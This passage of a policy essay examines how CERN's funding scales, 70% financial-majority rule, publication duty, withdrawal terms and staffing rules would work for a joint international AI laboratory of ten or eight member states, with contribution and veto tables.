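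The argument about bargaining power is more convincing for countries that would otherwise have little say. But a laboratory would take years to give them influence, and some have other sources of it. The Netherlands, for example, could press for a treaty without training a model, because it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

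## CERN's rules applied to a joint AI laboratory

If ten large economies founded an AI laboratory and split its budget using CERN's income-based scale, the United States would owe 39%, almost exactly the share Britain owed at ELDO. Under CERN's 70% test, the United States could by itself block the recommendation of the budget, which no member can do at CERN. Without the United States and China, the group would divide its costs much as CERN does, but it would lack the two countries that lead in AI.

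### Ten members or eight

The ten countries in the table have the largest economies of 2026, excluding Russia, which European governments would be unlikely to accept as a partner. Each country's share is its GDP divided by the group's total, using International Monetary Fund estimates for 2026. The table uses GDP in place of net national income, which CERN also estimates from GDP when income figures are missing.

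| State | Ten members (%) | Ten members, 25% cap (%) | Eight members (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0 | 25.0 | – |
| China | 25.7 | 25.0 | – |
| Germany | 6.5 | 9.3 | 18.5 |
| Japan | 5.2 | 7.3 | 14.7 |
| United Kingdom | 5.1 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| India | 4.8 | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| France | 4.2 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Italy | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Brazil | 3.2 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Canada | 3.0 | 4.2 | 8.4 |

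A 25% cap on contributions, like the one in CERN's original treaty, would cut the American contribution by more than a third and China's by very little. The other eight members would each pay 42% more to make up the difference. In the eight-member group, no member reaches 25%, so the cap would change nothing.

The next table shows which members could keep a budget from reaching the 70% financial majority if every member attended. It assumes that a state's capped share also counts as its weight in that majority.

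| Membership | One state alone | Two states together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, no cap | United States | China with Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom or India |
| Ten, 25% cap | None | The United States with China, or either of them with Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India or France |
| Eight | None | Germany with Japan, the United Kingdom, India or France |
| CERN in 2026 | None | Germany with the United Kingdom, France or Italy |

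The American veto does not depend on the choice of statistics. The US share would fall to 30% only if the country's ratio of net national income to GDP were a third lower than the average for the other nine members. The vetoes held by some pairs of members are much less certain. Germany and France together have 30.6% of the eight-member total on these figures, but 29.7% on the United Nations' figures for 2024.

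As at CERN, the Council could still overrule the committee. But if the United States then left, the other members' contributions would rise by 64%, compared with 63% for Britain's departure from ELDO.

The three largest payers in the eight-member group would owe 47.7% of the budget, close to the 48.5% at CERN. Unlike CERN, the group has no small payers, and Germany would pay only about twice as much as Canada. Approving a new programme would take six of the eight votes, and the six smallest payers would cover 67% of the cost, compared with 22.7% for the 17 smallest at CERN. Any majority that approved a programme in the eight-member laboratory would therefore pay most of its cost.

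If Estonia joined as a ninth member, it would owe 0.17% of the budget, the same share it pays at CERN, but would have a ninth of the votes.

### Paying by national income

A joint AI laboratory could use CERN's income formula with little change. Members would avoid the repeated bargaining over percentages that weakened ELDO, and their shares could be calculated from published statistics alone. The main difference from CERN would be the total amount members had to pay.

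Anthropic, a leading AI company, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That is more than three times what CERN's members contribute in a year. A joint laboratory spending at the same rate would need $22.4 billion a year for computing alone. With ten members, the United States would pay $8.7 billion of this, or $5.6 billion under the cap. With eight members, Germany would pay $4.1 billion, more than ten times its contribution to CERN, and Canada would pay $1.9 billion.

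The eight countries could afford it, since $22.4 billion is less than 0.1% of their combined GDP. Keeping up with the whole industry would be much harder to afford. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier, as Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. That would be 2.4% of the eight countries' combined GDP.

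Comparing a public laboratory with Anthropic probably exaggerates what the laboratory would need, because Anthropic uses much of its computing power to serve customers. Those customers paid it $11.6 billion in the same quarter, about two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing. A laboratory that sold nothing would need fewer chips, but taxpayers would have to provide all its money.

In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki want a European laboratory to sell its models and pay dividends to its members. CERN's income formula could accommodate this if each state's share of the dividends matched its share of the contributions. Equal votes would fit less well, because a state receiving 0.17% of the profits would have as much say over prices as one receiving 18.5%, and might prefer low prices for its own firms to larger dividends.

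### The financial majority

The laboratory could copy CERN's 70% test almost unchanged if it had eight members. With ten members, the test would let the United States veto any budget but give China no veto, and China would be unlikely to accept that.

The members could remove the American veto by capping shares and weighting votes by the capped figures. They could also use the lower of the two tests in CERN's Finance Committee, which requires 51% of all contributions. The other nine members would have 61%, so the United States could block a decision only with partners holding more than 10% between them, such as Germany and Japan. Lowering the threshold only to 60% would do very little, because the United States could still block decisions with Canada's support alone.

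None of these adjustments would let the United States and China pass a budget by themselves. Without a cap, the two countries would pay 64.7% of the budget, but it would still need votes from seven of the ten states if all of them voted.

### Yearly budgets

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the tasks become about ten times as long in a year. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and counts tasks that a model can complete half the time.

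Under CERN's financial protocol, the Director-General submits the estimates for the next calendar year by 1 September. An AI laboratory on this timetable would still be spending under its original plan 16 months later, when models could handle tasks about 20 times as long as those they could handle when the estimates were submitted. By then, managers might want a different training method or have found that they needed far more testing.

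CERN's rules allow some flexibility. The Council can ask for a revised budget at any time, and can delegate further powers to the Director-General by a two-thirds vote of all members. But moving money from one general heading of the budget to another requires the Finance Committee's permission. An AI laboratory would need broad headings, a reserve and a multi-year total, so that its director could change plans within those limits without a vote. That discretion is reasonable for buying chips, but it would be dangerous if the director could also decide to train or release a much more capable system just because the money was available.

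Part of the difficulty is that a government watching rivals advance every few months will be reluctant to wait for nine others, and may start its own project while the members are still negotiating the joint one. CERN's members could wait six months for Germany and Britain in 1994 because the only other collider of that kind had just been cancelled.

### The duty to publish

An AI laboratory would have to change CERN's duty to publish before adopting it, because the Convention lists no exceptions. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on weaknesses they had found in cryptography, which protects messages and payments. They had told the US government, and they restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

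A joint laboratory with CERN's duty to publish would have to make such a discovery available to criminals as well as to the people repairing the software. It could perhaps delay publication, since the Convention sets no deadline, but replacing a widely used encryption method can take years.

Restricting the finding would raise a problem that the two companies did not have. Every delegate on the laboratory's Council would represent a government, and most of those governments have intelligence services that would like to read other countries' messages. If the United States and China both belonged, each would want to have the details and keep them from the other. Staff could tell the Council only that a weakness existed, but the governments would then be voting on something they could not examine.

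Secrecy would also change the value of a vote. A state that is outvoted at CERN can still use the results, as can a state that never joined. If an AI laboratory reserved its results for members, a small country could join mainly to obtain them, and the large contributors would have good reason to keep it out.

A narrower duty to publish could still work. The laboratory could publish its safety methods and test results by default, and withhold a finding only if independent reviewers judged that publishing it would cause serious harm. Each restriction could end after a fixed period unless the members renewed it. This would preserve most of the openness that smaller members need, though a government could still press the reviewers to keep a useful finding secret.

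### Separate programmes and associate members

CERN's system of programmes would suit an AI laboratory that did several kinds of work. The laboratory could require every member to join a basic programme that tested models and studied their risks, and let states that wanted to train a frontier model pay for that separately. A reluctant government would then not delay the others, and no member would have to fund a system it considered unsafe.

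A joint AI laboratory would need to change CERN's rule about who votes. A state that stays out of a CERN programme generally has no vote on it, though the Convention makes an exception when a matter directly affects a programme the state does belong to. This is fair because another country's accelerator does the state no harm. But a country that declined to help train an AI model could still be harmed if somebody stole the model or it caused an accident. The laboratory could extend the exception to cover such risks, so that all members voted on safety conditions while only the participants voted on the budget.

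An AI laboratory's programmes would also be harder to keep separate than accelerators are. Within weeks, a model from the training programme would probably be writing code and running experiments for all the other programmes, so states that had not paid for it would still benefit.

Associate status would suit countries that mainly wanted to use the laboratory's systems. They could pay a reduced rate for access, without a vote or sight of confidential work. CERN's associates can read its published physics whatever their status, but associates of an AI laboratory would depend on services that the full members could withdraw. Their agreements would therefore need to guarantee access for a minimum period.

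An AI laboratory could also use a preliminary stage before full membership to see whether a government protects confidential information. At this stage in CERN, states cannot take part in the Finance Committee's formal votes but may join its straw votes. CERN's stage usually lasts two to five years, which would be very long for an AI laboratory because, at METR's rate, models would handle tasks about 100 times as long after two years.

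### Leaving with a copy

A state that leaves CERN takes home its trained physicists but cannot take the collider. The most valuable asset of a joint AI laboratory would be its models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Weights can be copied without affecting the original, and anyone with a copy and enough chips, including a state that had left, could run the model.

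CERN's notice period would worsen the problem, because a departing member's staff would have one to two years to learn as much as possible. Ending a state's access to confidential work on the day it gave notice, while still collecting its payments, would not solve this, because a government that knew the rule would copy what it wanted before announcing its departure. The laboratory therefore has to protect its work from every member at all times, for example by ensuring that no government ever holds a complete set of weights, as Forethought's plan would if the technology allowed it.

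Staff would still remember how they built the models, and no treaty could prevent them from using that knowledge at home, though its value might not last. At METR's rate of progress, the laboratory's models could, a year later, handle tasks ten times as long as a copied model could. That lead matters less if the copied model can already help someone build a weapon.

A host state could keep even more. CERN's magnets are of little use without the people and equipment around them, but a government that took over a data centre could use its chips for almost any purpose. Spreading the computing over several countries would reduce the loss but give the laboratory more sites to guard.

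Long contracts for computing power require a firmer commitment than CERN's members give. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $542–567 billion on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 300 years of CERN contributions at their 2026 level. Some of Anthropic's contracts run for up to 20 years, and the leases for its planned data centres last five. A laboratory whose members could leave after one or two years would have trouble getting such terms. CERN's minimum periods of participation could partly solve this, but they come with spending limits that any participant can refuse to raise, which would be a problem in a field where costs rise so fast.

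CERN's rules for closing would not work for an AI laboratory. CERN's members can divide a surplus of money among themselves, but if an AI laboratory had ten member governments, each could demand a full copy of its model. Dissolving the laboratory might then create ten national AI projects at the frontier, which its founders would presumably have wanted to prevent. The treaty would need to specify whether to destroy the weights or give them to a trusted keeper. Under CERN's rules, a dispute over the weights would go to the International Court of Justice, which usually takes years.

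### An international staff

An AI laboratory could adopt, word for word, CERN's ban on staff taking instructions from governments. CERN relies mostly on trust to uphold the ban, and it does little secret work that a government could ask about. The ban would matter even more at an AI laboratory, because a single employee could copy model weights or weaken a safety test for a government.

If the laboratory employed both Americans and Chinese, each government would want the other's citizens screened but not its own. If every member state could reject any candidate, the staff would soon lose their independence. The laboratory would do better to run its own security checks on everyone to the same standard, give few people access to the model weights, and require two people of different nationalities for the most sensitive operations.

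The host country would still have considerable influence. CERN's Convention lets each member apply its own laws on entry and residence, so a host could keep out a rival's researchers by refusing them visas. The founders would have to settle the entry rules for researchers in the host agreement.

Hiring would be hard even without these restrictions. Reddel and Pataki cite a study that found 55% of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain. They suggest recruiting a few famous researchers to attract others, as the American and British governments did for their AI safety institutes.

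### When companies already lead

No company was building large accelerators for physics in 1953, so CERN's founders did not have to persuade one to share its work. Governments founding an AI laboratory now would need AI companies' knowledge or have to compete with them. They might also depend on these companies for equipment. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and warns investors that these suppliers are also competitors and might meet their own needs first. A joint laboratory would face the same risk if it relied on such suppliers.

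Governments could hardly buy control of Anthropic in the market. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an ownership structure that separates votes from money more completely than CERN does. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. An independent trust, also without a financial interest, can elect a majority of the directors. Most of the non-voting shares belong to business partners, who, much like CERN's associates, provide money and have no vote.

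The planned share sale would raise $56–63 billion for the company without requiring a vote by any government. That would pay for at least two and a half years of computing at the rate Anthropic spent in the spring of 2026.

Whatever its share in a joint laboratory, the United States has legal power over Anthropic that the other members lack. If the laboratory relied on American companies, the United States could restrict what they supplied and so stop work it had failed to vote down. The income formula doesn't reflect this power, because it measures the size of an economy and not who has the chips or the best models. The United States might well ask for credit for its companies' work, but CERN's treaty covers only the opposite case, in which a newcomer pays towards machines existing members have already built.

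A more modest laboratory would be easier to start. Under the Convention, CERN must avoid duplicating work in its members' own laboratories, as far as its aims allow. An AI laboratory under the same rule would leave most product development to companies and concentrate on work they neglect. Reddel and Pataki see an opening in safety research because companies neglect it. The laboratory would still need access to the companies' newest models, which would require agreements with them or laws making them cooperate.

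### Building a system and deploying it

CERN's main decisions are whether to build something and how to pay for it. Once a collider is ready, turning it on is mostly a technical matter. After building a model, an AI laboratory would still have to decide whether to keep it for research, sell access to it or publish the weights. People outside the laboratory, including those in countries that never joined, would bear much of the risk.

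The laboratory would do better with different voting rules for spending money and for releasing models. It makes sense to take contributions into account in votes on spending, since a majority cannot build a data centre that the largest contributors refuse to fund. Contributions are a poor guide to who should decide on release, because a harmful model could hurt members that pay little. Canada would pay 3% of the ten-member laboratory's costs, but a model that helped criminals attack hospitals could hurt it as badly as any other country.

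Giving each state an equal vote, whatever it pays, also carries a risk. Seven of the ten members could approve a release under CERN's two-thirds rule, and the seven smallest payers would have contributed 28.7% of the money. Those seven might release a model over the objections of the United States, China and Germany because they expected to benefit while the other three dealt with the consequences.

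Members who wrongly refuse to build a data centre can approve it later, but they cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them by mistake. This is a reason to require a higher majority for release than for spending, and to let a minority suspend a system that is already in use. Four states out of ten might be enough for a suspension, followed by a full vote within days.

How long an approval lasts would matter as much as the size of the majority required. CERN's agreement with the institute in Dubna continued because ending it took a two-thirds vote. In a laboratory of ten states where decisions took seven votes, four states could keep an AI model in service by abstaining if it ran until the members voted to withdraw it. The same four could end its use if its approval expired every few months unless the members voted to renew it.

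Refusing to deploy a model can be dangerous. A model that could find and repair weaknesses in power stations might be urgently needed, and people could die if a rule let four governments delay it. The members could require a smaller majority to allow limited uses, such as giving selected defenders access, than to publish the weights.

A model can be dangerous before it is released, because somebody can steal it and the laboratory's own staff may rely on it long before outsiders do. A very large training run should therefore have to pass both the vote on money and the vote on safety.

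### The case for and against equal votes

Equal votes would give weaker states some assurance that the strongest would not use the laboratory for their own ends. Weaker states might be asked to give up their own AI projects or to let inspectors into their data centres. They would be more likely to agree, and to keep to the agreement, if they helped make the decisions. Unlike a small investor's share, an equal vote also lets a delegation receive the papers, hear the arguments and look for allies before a decision.

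A sceptic can reply that equal votes mean little if one country has the chips and the companies. The United States could ignore a vote it lost, or put pressure on the governments that outvoted it. Ten governments would not represent the world either, since more than 180 countries would have no vote, and India would have the same vote as Canada despite having more than 30 times as many people.

These replies weaken the claim to legitimacy more than the argument about reassurance. Even a powerful state loses something by openly breaking a rule it agreed to, and the smaller members would at least know it had done so. If the founders thought population important, they could add a second tally weighted by population, though China and India would dominate it.

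The objection that no leading state would accept equal votes is harder to answer. The United States would pay 39% of the costs for 10% of the votes, and its companies are already at the frontier of AI without a joint laboratory. Britain and France, by contrast, could not easily have built CERN's first machines alone. They also knew in advance what they were paying for, whereas nobody can describe the AI systems of five years from now in a treaty annex.

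A leading state might still accept equal votes on a limited set of questions, especially where it needs other countries' cooperation. These could include common safety tests, accident reporting and inspection rules. The United States would lose little by being outvoted on the format of an accident report, and it would gain information from countries that might otherwise keep their failures secret. It might accept equal votes on more questions if its lead shrank, or if a serious accident convinced its government that it could not manage the danger alone.

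This objection largely wouldn't apply to the eight-member laboratory. Germany would pay 18.5% of the costs and have 12.5% of the votes, a much smaller gap than it already accepts at CERN. But the eight members' decisions wouldn't bind the American or Chinese companies unless the members made compliance a condition for selling AI in their markets.
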